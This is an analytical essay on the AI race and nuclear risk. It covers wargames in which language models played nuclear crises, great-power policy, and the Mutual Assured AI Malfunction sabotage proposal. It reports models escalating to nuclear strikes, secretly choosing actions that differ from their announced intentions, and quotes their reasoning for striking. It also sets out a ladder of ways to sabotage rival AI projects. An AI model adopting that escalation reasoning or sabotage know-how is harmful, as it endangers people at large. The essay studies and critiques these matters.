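A war over Taiwan seems the most likely setting for an attack on a rival's AI, so it matters whether such a war could turn nuclear. The Heritage Foundation (2026) tested this in an exercise called Azure Dragon, with 15 players from politics, policy and defence. A Red Team and a Blue Team each advised one side's leaders.

Keay and Peters (2026) report the exercise's finding in *From Catastrophic Stability to Optimal Instability* that a limited nuclear war could grow out of intense conventional fighting. They think the war might then settle into a fragile balance, in which both sides have strong reasons to escalate but also to avoid an unlimited war. They use this finding to argue for a stronger American nuclear force in the region.

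Proud Prophet, an American war game held in 1983, ended very differently. The European Leadership Network recounts that it finished in a simulated nuclear exchange and a ruined world, which shocked the participants and helped turn US policy away from the idea that nuclear escalation could be controlled. Both outcomes are possible, and neither game can show which is more likely. It would be unwise to plan on a nuclear war staying limited just because 15 people found that plausible.

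### Language models as nuclear leaders

Human players are expensive and available only for a short time, whereas a language model can play the same crisis hundreds of times and write down its reasons at every step. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues put commercial models into simulated international conflicts. Discover's *AI wargames more likely to end in nuclear attack* reports that the models unexpectedly escalated situations that had seemed neutral. Those models are now old, and the simulated conflicts were much simpler than the ones in later studies.

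The best-known recent study is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. It set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against each other. Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models produced about 780,000 words of reasoning.

The two imaginary states resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has 1,944 nuclear warheads and better technology, and the other has 347 warheads and a much larger army. In each turn, a model assesses the situation, predicts its rival's next move, announces an intention and then secretly chooses an action, which may differ from what it announced. Both sides move at the same time, choosing from 30 options that range from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. The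 side that chooses the more escalatory action gains territory, and a large enough gain wins the game outright.

The table counts each model's 14 appearances, with a game against itself counting twice.

| Highest step reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A limited nuclear strike, or any higher step | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| A threat to destroy cities, or any higher step | 9 | 4 | 5 |
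| All-out nuclear war | 0 | 1 | 2 |

At least one side reached the level of a limited nuclear strike in 20 of the 21 games, or 95%. Payne's count includes every step above a limited strike, and two of those steps are threats to attack cities, so a model that threatened a city without firing anything would count as having used nuclear weapons. The number of games with an actual nuclear strike may therefore be lower than 20, though the models were clearly quick to turn to nuclear weapons. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* interpreted the figure as meaning that a weapon had exploded in each of the 20. King's College used more careful wording in *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026).

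Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them in any game. The mildest option any model chose was to return all forces to their starting positions. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 moves at the nuclear level, which included threats and strikes.

### What the models wrote about winning and striking first

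GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most from one scenario to another. In scenarios without a deadline it was cautious, lost all four games against other models and reached the level of a nuclear strike in only one of six appearances. In scenarios with a deadline, it reached that level in all eight appearances and won six. In one scenario, whoever held more territory after 15 turns would win a whole deposit of rare minerals. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and ordered a limited nuclear strike. It wrote that "there is no future turn to recover" and that, although the strike was extremely dangerous, "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

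People who expect superintelligence to be decisive describe the AI race similarly, as a contest with a point after which the loser can't catch up. GPT-5.2's behaviour fits the theory that a state facing such a point will take risks it would otherwise refuse. But the deadline may not have been the only cause. Payne notes that he built deadlines into particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Three of the four scenarios with deadlines also described graver dangers, such as an enemy plot to overthrow the government.

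In one scenario, the models were told that the enemy was preparing a massive nuclear attack and that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate". Gemini launched an all-out nuclear attack on the fourth turn, after its opponent had announced a final nuclear warning three turns in a row. Gemini took these announcements as cover for a coming strike. In a game against Gemini, Claude began by returning its forces to their starting positions. It had noticed that its military intelligence was described elsewhere as having significant gaps, and reasoned that acting on a false report could cause the war it wanted to avoid. It later won by escalating gradually.

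Claude's caution did not extend to other scenarios. When it played a rising power, it wrote that it had to press its advantage because the opportunity might not come again. In many games it threatened to destroy cities, but it never did so.

### Objections to the study

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) describes the headlines about Payne's study, including one about "bloodthirsty" AI, as alarming. Critics reply that the models were following their instructions. Gemini justified its attack by writing that "the window for preemptive action is closing", which repeats the instructions almost word for word. Claude's line about an opportunity that might not return also came from its scenario, as Claude noted. Payne found this kind of reasoning in every game about a rising power and counts it as support for theories of preventive war, but that support is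 weak if the models were repeating what he had told them.

The instructions for the first-strike scenario set the chance of an enemy attack ($q$ in the earlier crisis model) close to 1 and made the loss from striking first much smaller than the loss from waiting, so striking is the correct answer. The scenario tests whether an AI model acts on what it is told, but not whether it can judge if that information is true, which is the hard part of a real crisis.

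*AI Goes Nuclear* (2026), a news report, says that a senior RAND researcher asked whether the game's design encouraged escalation. The rules make this a reasonable question. Nuclear fighting wears down both sides' forces, but dead civilians and ruined cities do not count against a player. If both sides choose all-out war in the same turn, the game ends in mutual destruction. If only one does, it can win immediately, before the other side can retaliate.

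Under the earlier break-even formula for a first strike, an attacker needs to be more than 91% sure of success if ruin is ten times as bad as winning is good. Payne's game leaves ruin out of its score, so any chance of winning justifies an attack by a player who would otherwise lose. The game therefore resembles a world in which second-strike capability has already disappeared. It illustrates what some people fear from superintelligence, but it is a poor guide to a crisis between states that can still retaliate.

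The rules also produced two of the three all-out wars. Every move at the nuclear level carried a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that would escalate it by one to three steps. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war. In one game it chose several limited strikes, in another it issued a final warning, and accidents turned both into attacks on cities. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on LessWrong, objects that Payne sometimes writes as if GPT-5.2 had been willing to launch all-out war. It adds that both games ended immediately, so GPT-5.2 could not tell its opponent that the attack was unintended. The accident rate is also invented. If each nuclear move carries a 10% risk, the chance of at least one accident in 20 moves is 88%, and nobody knows whether real forces are anywhere near that unreliable.

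The models behaved differently under the same rules, so prompts and scoring cannot fully explain their behaviour. In a scenario about reassuring allies, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond hints of nuclear use. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities and finished within 16 turns. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from its training, in which people reward the answers they prefer, but he cannot confirm this from outside the company. Developers have since replaced all three models. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), published in August, extends this kind of test to the spread of nuclear weapons and to arms control.

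### Whether a model's choices would matter

Some critics think these simulations are irrelevant because people decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no political leader would hand the most important decision of their life to a machine, or follow its advice against their own judgement. It cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects, none of which involved nuclear decisions. Payne agrees that nobody proposes letting language models make such decisions, but he is more concerned about their use in choosing targets, judging how a rival will react and communicating in a crisis.

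The essay is probably right about the launch order, but it underrates the influence of AI advice, as the near-boarding of the Chinese ship showed. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) also suggests that people will take such advice. It compared human and AI versions of the US National Security Council in a simulated Taiwan crisis. The AI version proposed measures the humans had not considered, such as evacuation plans and a public information campaign. The human players said afterwards that they would probably have considered these ideas, and often adopted them, if an AI assistant had raised them during the game. These suggestions were harmless, though, and players might have examined a proposal to strike first more closely.

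The AI Frontiers essay treats what people will believe as the greater danger. Before the First World War, many thought that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker. That belief helped speed the outbreak of war in 1914, but the technology turned out to favour the defender. According to the essay, there is a similar belief today that AI rewards whoever strikes first.

### People and models compared

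Few studies have put people and AI models through the same simulated crisis. Lamparth and colleagues did so in 2024 with a confrontation between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was worded. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article from the British defence institute RUSI, compares model runs with human exercises. It finds that nuclear use is most plausible when a state's critical interests are at stake but its survival is not, and that escalation often stays limited.

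RAND's human players became more aggressive if they thought that being first would be decisive, and GPT-5.2 similarly became more aggressive when it had no later turn in which to recover. But RAND's players had to judge the advantage for themselves and spent much of their time questioning the evidence, whereas most of the models' instructions stated what was at stake. A model can question its briefing, as Claude did when it refused to trust an alarming report, but others may not, and Gemini attacked in the same scenario.

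Payne suggests that the models used nuclear weapons so readily because they feel no fear, whereas fear helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. People at a RAND exercise don't fear for their lives either, and it is hard to say how real terror would change their decisions. Terror can make leaders back away from war or, as Schelling showed, strike first because they expect to be attacked.

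The weapons in these games are just as artificial. Payne's models had warhead totals and a rating for how well their forces would survive, but no submarines that an enemy had to find. Two Moonshots was about a race to build AGI, and no player had to decide whether to trust a plan for destroying China's arsenal. If a game's organisers announce that one side's AI has located every enemy missile, the players know it is true, whereas a real president would have to consider whether the AI was wrong. Nobody can write a realistic part for a superintelligent opponent either, because its most dangerous moves would be ones the organisers hadn't thought of.

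RAND's players also represented only the American side. In Azure Dragon, people recruited by an American think-tank played the Chinese leadership's advisers. They could make an informed guess about whether Beijing would try to copy, ignore or attack an American lead in AI, but Chinese officials might see the choice differently.

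## What the United States, China and Russia have said and done

Governments' speeches, weapons spending and decisions to let treaties lapse give some idea of whether they believe they are in an AI race, whether they expect the winner to dominate the rest, and whether they have changed their nuclear forces because of AI. American leaders plainly believe they are in a race, and some talk as if winning it would bring dominance. The evidence about China is mixed. Almost nothing in public suggests that the United States, China or Russia has altered its nuclear forces because it expects a rival's AI to disarm it.

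### American talk of winning

In its 2024 annual report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI. The report's chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) warned that Chinese technology might erode deterrence in the Pacific and tip the global balance of power. The chapter discusses AI alongside quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries, so "deterrence" here probably means America's ability to discourage a Chinese attack in the region. The warning has little to do with whether American missiles would survive an attack.

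Congress has not set up such a programme. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project, applies AI to scientific research, and private companies still build the leading American models. But people in government had already encountered the thinking behind the recommendation. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, three ideas became popular in Washington after ChatGPT's release: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. The Biden administration tried to slow China down by restricting its access to advanced chips.

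Trump has said much the same in public. On 13 September 2026 he told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins with AI wins" and argued that winning would help to deal with the technology's risks (*While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue*, 2026). He also wrote online that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (*Trump tells Americans not to 'kill the golden goose'*, 2026). *Whoever wins AI race will dominate the world* (Innocent, 2026) reports him as saying that the winner will gain a decisive global advantage. On 29 September, days after hosting Xi Jinping in Washington, he said he believed the race would have no second place, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026).

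These remarks could refer to anything from company profits to world domination, and Trump's quoted words do not mention nuclear weapons. His chip policy is also hard to reconcile with the most alarming interpretation, that he fears Chinese AI would disarm the United States. His administration let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that Washington has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race. Officials have argued that such sales keep China dependent on American technology, so the policy is compatible with wanting to win. In November 2026 the administration tightened the rules again, including those on Chinese customers who rent computing power abroad.

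The most aggressive proposal has come from outside the government. The Washington think-tank CNAS published *Superpowers and AGI* shortly before the September summit. The paper's author, the former White House official Jacob Stokes, doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance, but he wants the government to study how it could stop China from getting AGI first. His options include diplomacy, espionage, cyber attacks and military strikes on Chinese data centres, possibly before China had finished its system. He says agencies should work out which sites they would hit, with what weapons, and how likely general war would be. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called it reckless to bomb data centres over what China might do with them later.

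Stokes's proposal concerns a leading state that fears being overtaken. RAND's analysts considered such a state more likely to attack than one already behind. The proposal comes from a think-tank report, not government policy, and planners study many operations that no president would approve. But Chinese officials can read the report and cannot see whether the Pentagon has acted on it. Even a feasibility study could raise Beijing's estimate of the chance of an attack.

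Surveys provide little evidence about public support for preventive attack. In the 2023 survey of AI experts, more than half of the participants saw at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Many experts therefore take seriously the sudden shift in power that, in theory, makes preventive war tempting. An Annenberg poll in 2026 found that 61% of Americans, and 54% of Republicans, opposed a new data centre in their own community. Neither result shows how many people would support bombing a data centre in another country.

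### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Xi describes AI as a field for cooperation. On 17 July 2026 he gave the opening speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The first of his four main points was openness, including open-source software and shared research, according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). Yicai's *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026) reports that he also asked how people could ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions.

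The speech was also competitive. Vaid (2026), in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*, describes it as AI diplomacy meant to challenge American dominance. China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at the conference. Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They seem to have had in mind a contest for partners and customers, which has no end point and would not threaten any country's missiles. But a speech to foreign guests is weak evidence of what Xi tells his generals.

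Chinese researchers are trying to build AGI. *China's Cognitive AI Research*, a study by Georgetown University's CSET, examined scientific papers from 2018 to 2022. Most were about routine uses of AI, but a significant number dealt with technologies that might lead to AGI, and CSET concluded that China's stated ambition was genuine. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues that the Communist Party now sees AGI as attainable and necessary, and wants to combine it with the use of AI throughout the economy. It quotes Wu Yongming, the head of Alibaba, who called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal.

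Rendall and colleagues accept that the United States and China compete but doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see less secrecy and weaker technology controls than in the nuclear arms race, and say China does not obviously talk or act in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people linked to the United States have created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing for lasting dominance. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than the officials they advise and may profit from those officials' fear.

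CNAS takes a position between these views, finding that AGI is rising among Beijing's priorities but is not yet its "North Star". This seems the best reading of the public evidence. China's research on AGI shows that it wants the technology, but not that it believes whoever comes second will be helpless.

Chinese companies also publish many of their best models for anyone to download and run. A government that expected the next model to be a decisive weapon would be unlikely to allow this. But publishing also makes sense for a country that is some months behind, because it attracts users and undercuts the leader's prices, and Beijing could stop the practice as its companies caught up. The published models also reveal little about any secret military project, which might be run very differently.

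*Can the U.S. and China deny AI*, an online essay about when a state might bomb a rival's data centres, offers another explanation for China's calm. It argues that China is set to lose the race because the United States has far more computing power, and that neither government has fully grasped this. If so, China could become less restrained once it realises it is losing. Rendall and colleagues also warn that American talk of a race could push China into one.

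### Russia's older fears

Russia's best-known statement on AI came in September 2017, when Vladimir Putin told schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world. He added that nobody should have a monopoly, and that Russia would share its knowledge if it came out ahead. In November 2025 he said that Russia could not depend on foreign AI models, and spoke of technological sovereignty. That is a more modest goal than leading the world in AI, and it fits a country with little advanced AI of its own.

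Russia's nuclear programmes reflect an older worry about missile defence. When Putin presented Poseidon and several other new weapons in March 2018, he described them as a reply to American missile defences and to Washington's withdrawal in 2002 from the treaty that had limited such defences. These weapons could also help Russia against defences that AI had improved. Russia has been silent on superintelligence, but it may therefore already have some protection against it without having thought much about the subject.

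### Why nuclear forces are changing

The nuclear situation has worsened while the AI race has sped up, but causes other than the race are enough to explain most of the nuclear developments.

| Change | Main causes | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|
| New START expired in February 2026 | War in Ukraine and American worry about China's arsenal | None apparent |
| China built silos and early-warning systems | Probably fear of American missiles and missile defences | None apparent at the start |
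| The United States began Golden Dome in 2025 | Rivals' ballistic, cruise and hypersonic missiles | Could improve the shield |
| Russia developed Poseidon | American missile defences | None apparent |
| All three began adding AI to command systems | Desire to process information faster | Direct |

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, says the war in Ukraine and American concern about China's build-up were the main obstacles to extending it. Putin offered in 2025 to keep to the limits for another year, but Trump wanted a new and better treaty. Neither leader gave AI as the reason for the impasse.

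China's build-up also began too early for the present AI race to have started it. Analysts found the new silo fields in satellite pictures in 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. In July 2026 China fired a test missile into the Pacific. Perry World House counts this as the third such test, after one in the 1980s and one in 2024, and says it highlighted continuing uncertainty about why China is expanding its forces. AI may now be one of China's reasons, but the test launch cannot show whether it is.

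The United States and Russia have been able to launch on warning, firing before incoming warheads arrive, since the Cold War. Russia's published 2020 doctrine already listed reliable warning of a ballistic missile attack among the conditions for using nuclear weapons. China is now developing a similar posture, which the Pentagon calls "early warning counterstrike". The policy makes sense for a country with hundreds of silos at known locations, regardless of AI developments, but it would still make a false alarm during an AI race more dangerous.

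These changes are only weak evidence that a government fears AI. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that Beijing expects AI to threaten its deterrent. The probability that China would build new silos might be 90% if Beijing expected this and 80% if it didn't, since it would have other reasons to build them. Seeing the silos should then raise the analyst's estimate from 20% to only 22%. Better evidence would be precautions that are useful mainly against a rival with excellent sensors or hackers, such as mesh over the roads that missile trucks use, or command links that share no software. A government might be able to hide some of these precautions, but hundreds of miles of covered road would be very hard to hide.

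AI is changing nuclear practice most clearly in military command systems. The Arms Control Association writes that the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces are racing to put AI into both conventional and nuclear command systems, hoping to gain what the Pentagon calls "decision advantage". They want to handle more information more quickly in a crisis. This motive is different from fear of a rival's superintelligence, but putting AI into command systems may create some of the same dangers.

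A rival may also connect programmes that began separately. Trump announced Golden Dome as a defence against missiles. In August 2026, Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, said the United States would focus on limited nuclear options that "stand the chance of favorably managing escalation", as quoted by Perry World House. Neither policy depends on superintelligence. But a Chinese planner might see a missile shield, more usable nuclear weapons and a president's talk of winning AI as parts of one plan to escape retaliation, and the policies' separate origins would not be enough to disprove this.

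### The Trump–Xi meetings and human control

After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China announced that it and the United States would hold an official dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Washington did not immediately confirm this (CSIS, *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*). Trump also indicated after the visit that a conversation about nuclear arms control had begun (Arms Control Association, *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*).

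The United States and China went further at the September summit in Washington, agreeing to create a channel for AI-related incidents, hold a dialogue on AI in November, and sign a memorandum on preventing and handling crises between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). China's one-page statement gave few details. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that the leaders also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. That could cause confusion, since the term would cover customer-service chatbots as well as systems that might find submarines.

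A working channel could prevent some mistakes. If American officers had been able to ask Beijing about the ship's cargo in the spring of 2026, they might have found the error in their intelligence report sooner, provided they trusted the answer. The channel would do less about the race itself. Sarah Kreps told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have stressed AI's value in global competition, which makes it very hard for them to take bold steps together.

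In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised that people would keep control of nuclear weapons. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control any decision to use them, though Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that this was not a formal agreement. Russia joined neither statement. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic "dead hand" system, and Rendall and colleagues think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

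When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they went beyond nuclear weapons and agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI, according to the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at another of "major military" operations. The broader wording would forbid even a small drone to choose its own target, while the narrower one might allow thousands of such drones once a general had approved the operation. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

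Perry World House says that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but have not formally committed to renouncing one. The Arms Control Association says that governments have not agreed on definitions and have no way to hold each other to account. A commitment would also be hard to verify, because an inspector who saw an officer at a console could not tell whether the officer ever disagreed with the computer.

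These promises reduce the danger of a machine starting a war without permission. They do little to reassure a government that fears a disarming strike, because its rival could promise to keep a human in charge and still use AI to locate every missile.

### Attacks on data centres

States have started to bomb data centres, though apparently not to win an AI race. In March 2026 Iran struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. *Data Center Warfare* (Vogt and Kollars, 2026) describes the strikes as part of Iran's retaliation against American interests across the region, after the United States and Israel attacked its armed forces and senior leaders in February. Iran was already at war, was not a leading AI power and had no prospect of stopping American companies from building AGI, so the strikes are poor evidence that a state would begin a war to prevent superintelligence.

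They do show that commercial data centres can become targets. Vogt and Kollars expect the largest new sites to have high strategic value, and think new clusters of data centres could change how armed forces plan for war in Asia and the Pacific. American companies have placed some of their computers in countries without nuclear weapons. A rival might think it could hit those sites without the risk that bombing Virginia or Texas would carry. Hitting them instead would reduce $e$, the chance of escalation to nuclear war in the sabotage inequality, but it would also reduce $s$, the chance of success, if the most important training runs took place in the United States.

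No state is publicly known to have bombed another's AI facilities in 2025 or 2026 to stop it from reaching AGI. Covert action is harder to rule out. According to CSIS, Trump said in May that he had raised cyber security with Xi and that Xi had talked about American attacks on China. DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion among China specialists at Stanford, describes tit-for-tat cybersecurity measures aimed at frontier models. Ordinary spying could explain much of this activity.

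Nuclear weapons have not stopped all bombing between the states that own them. In May 2025, during a conflict that lasted only days, India struck targets deep inside Pakistan. The Arms Control Association says India attacked infrastructure connected with Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan did not respond with a nuclear strike. A government that wanted to bomb a rival's data centre could cite this as proof that a conventional attack need not lead to a nuclear response. But this was a single conflict over a long-standing dispute, and neither side claimed that the other was about to gain permanent dominance.

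### Taiwan and its chips

The existing dispute most directly tied to the race is over Taiwan. Chinese leaders regard the island as part of China, and the United States sells it weapons. Taiwan's largest chipmaker, TSMC, makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including the Nvidia processors that train many American AI models. American export rules stop TSMC from making equally advanced chips for Chinese AI companies.

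China would therefore lose less than the United States if a blockade or war stopped production in Taiwan. Suppose American companies have 200 units of computing power and add 100 a year, 90 of them from Taiwan, while Chinese companies have 40 and add 20 a year, 5 of them from Taiwan. If supplies from Taiwan continued, American companies would keep five times as much computing power as Chinese companies. If those supplies stopped, American companies would add only 10 units a year and Chinese companies 15.

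| Ratio of American to Chinese computing power | Supplies continue | Supplies stop |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| After one year | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| After five years | 5.0 | 2.2 |

These invented figures illustrate how cutting off the supply of chips would slow the leader without stopping it, because the computers already in American data centres would keep running. If the United States were months from superintelligence, an attack on Taiwan would come too late, and China would have started a war with a nuclear power for very little. If the race lasted another decade, the same attack could close much of the gap. A long race may therefore give China more reason to attack Taiwan, while in a short one the American data centres would be the more useful target.

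The United States and China already had reasons to fight or hold back over Taiwan that were unrelated to AGI. Xi warned Trump in May 2026 that the two countries could come into conflict if they mishandled the issue, and the White House summary of the meeting did not mention Taiwan, according to Commersant's *China to buy 17 bil in US farm products per year*. Washington had announced an \$11 billion arms package for the island in December 2025 but had not begun to deliver it by the May summit, according to Sentinel Colorado. Trump has complained that Taiwan "stole" America's chip industry, and he wants Taiwan to pay for American protection.

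These mixed signals could lead Beijing to expect that Washington would not fight for Taiwan, although American dependence on the island's chips gives Washington a strong reason to. As more factories open in the United States, that reason will weaken, and China will be less able to slow American AI by cutting Taiwan off. China's own dependence is falling too. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while they tried to develop their own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind. If he is right, the gap in computing power will last for years, and Taiwan will remain the only place where China could narrow it by force without first attacking the United States.

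## Proposals to prevent attacks: threats of sabotage, restraint and resilience

The steps that the United States and China have agreed on so far would do little to reassure a government that thinks a rival's AI is about to make its own nuclear weapons useless. Researchers have proposed several ways to make such a government less likely to attack. They disagree most about whether large AI projects should be easy or hard to sabotage. Some want every project to stay vulnerable so that nobody dares to bid for dominance, while others want projects protected well enough that attacking them is pointless.

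### How deterrence by sabotage would work

In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They expect that no great power will stand by while a rival builds superintelligence, because the rival might use it to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger every country. Either prospect would give other states reason to sabotage the project, and a government that expected sabotage would have less reason to begin. Hendrycks and colleagues think great powers are already in this situation, because data centres and company networks are easy to attack, and they want to make the situation less dangerous.

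The clearest proposed trigger for sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research and design their successors without people. A company whose staff use AI to write code would not cross this line, but the difference is one of degree. If AI did 60% of a laboratory's research last year and 90% this year, rivals would have to decide what share was too high.

Sabotage could take several forms, from the mildest to the most severe.

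| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Spying | Reading developers' messages, breaking into their phones |
| Covert sabotage | Using insiders to alter training data, making chips fail more often |
| Open cyber attack | Deleting code, shutting down a data centre's cooling or power |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or the power plants that supply them |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

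A saboteur would begin with mild steps and go further only if the project continued. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, so the victim might not realise that anyone had interfered.

Hendrycks and colleagues add measures to keep sabotage from growing into war. Governments would tell each other which steps they might take, so that nobody mistook a cyber attack on a data centre for the start of a larger war. They would build better cyber weapons to avoid using missiles, and put large data centres far from cities, as they did with missile silos. Inspections would help them tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs chatbots. Human inspectors might learn secrets, so an AI could examine the code on site and report only whether the project broke the rules. States would also agree not to fortify their data centres, an idea modelled on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty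 of 1972, in which the superpowers limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other's retaliation.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) addresses the fear of being overtaken, because a state that knows it can still stop its rival next year has less reason to start a war this year. But it could worsen the fear of attack, since each government would be permanently threatening an industry that the other depends on. For MAIM to keep the peace, rivals have to recognise what would trigger sabotage, sabotage has to work, governments have to believe the threat, and the victim's response has to stop short of nuclear war.

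### Whether rivals could see the trigger

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to monitor each other's progress than the designers of MAIM admit. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warned in a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), that poor intelligence could lead governments to attack too early. In a passage Mazarr later quoted in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, they predicted that each side would watch the other almost to the point of paranoia, which could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

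Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would improve visibility. They are right that states would fear a hidden breakthrough anyway, but a government that had promised to act on its suspicions would be under more pressure to do so. It also could not rely on inspections at first, because the basic version of MAIM is supposed to work without a treaty.

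David Abecassis, an AI governance researcher, objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts put it at months to years, and that states could agree on an earlier trigger if necessary. If a rival needed two months to notice a recursion and three more to decide on an attack, a recursion lasting a year would leave it seven months to act, but one lasting three weeks would be over before the rival noticed. An earlier trigger would leave more time, but it would also apply to more projects that would never have produced a decisive weapon.

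Several critics also complain that MAIM has no clear red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without exact limits. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyber attack on US infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down the power grid to test where that line is. Unlike a blackout, however, a recursion could escape rivals' notice. Oscar Delaney, who wrote the IAPS review of this debate, adds that the United States could enlarge its training runs a little at a time, so that no single increase gave China a clear reason to act.

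### Whether sabotage would work

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI development is easy to disrupt because security at most laboratories is lax, chip supply chains are fragile, and the largest data centres give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still damage it, and a rival could attack during construction.

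Developers might instead spread training over many sites. They may also need less computing power as their methods improve. One reader of Delaney's review calculated that if training efficiency triples every year, a model that costs \$1 billion to train now will cost about \$4 million in five years. A state could easily hide a project of that size, so MAIM would probably weaken over time.

Even effective sabotage may not deter a determined state. Rehman and colleagues point out that a state that gives up its project loses the project, and that a state whose rivals sabotage it loses much the same. Abecassis likewise thinks the cost of an attack would be too low to stop a committed racer. Suppose success would be worth 100 to a state, the project costs 5, and rivals have a 90% chance of stopping it. The state can expect a gain of

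$$0.1 \times 100 - 5 = 5$$

so it races. If a successful attack also did 10 units of damage beyond the project, the state would expect to lose 4 and would do better to stop. The threat is therefore more likely to deter if the attack would go well beyond the AI project, but such an attack is also more likely to start a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even if the race continued. The racing state would have to divert resources from research to protection, and if it refused to negotiate or allow inspections, other states would have good evidence of its intentions. This would slow some projects, but protection can also increase a project's expected gain. In the example, it might cost another 7 and cut the chance of successful sabotage from 90% to 80%, which would raise the expected gain from 5 to 8. The state would then fortify its project and keep racing. It might also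 race faster because, as Rehman and colleagues point out, a state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could use it to prevent the attack.

### Whether anyone would believe the threat

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that governments would have the foresight to take drastic action against a rival's AI, and Abecassis agrees. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and military hackers need little excuse to spy on a rival's technology or prepare to disrupt it, because that is already their job. Their argument is convincing for spying and cyberattacks, and players in a RAND war game reportedly favoured acquiring or disrupting a rival's model. The argument is much weaker evidence that a president would approve a missile strike.

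Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that either country would gain a decisive lead, since American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. The recursion would then have to be fast enough to frighten rivals but slow enough for them to stop it. Delaney's review recognises this trade-off and suggests that a recursion lasting months to years would probably meet both requirements.

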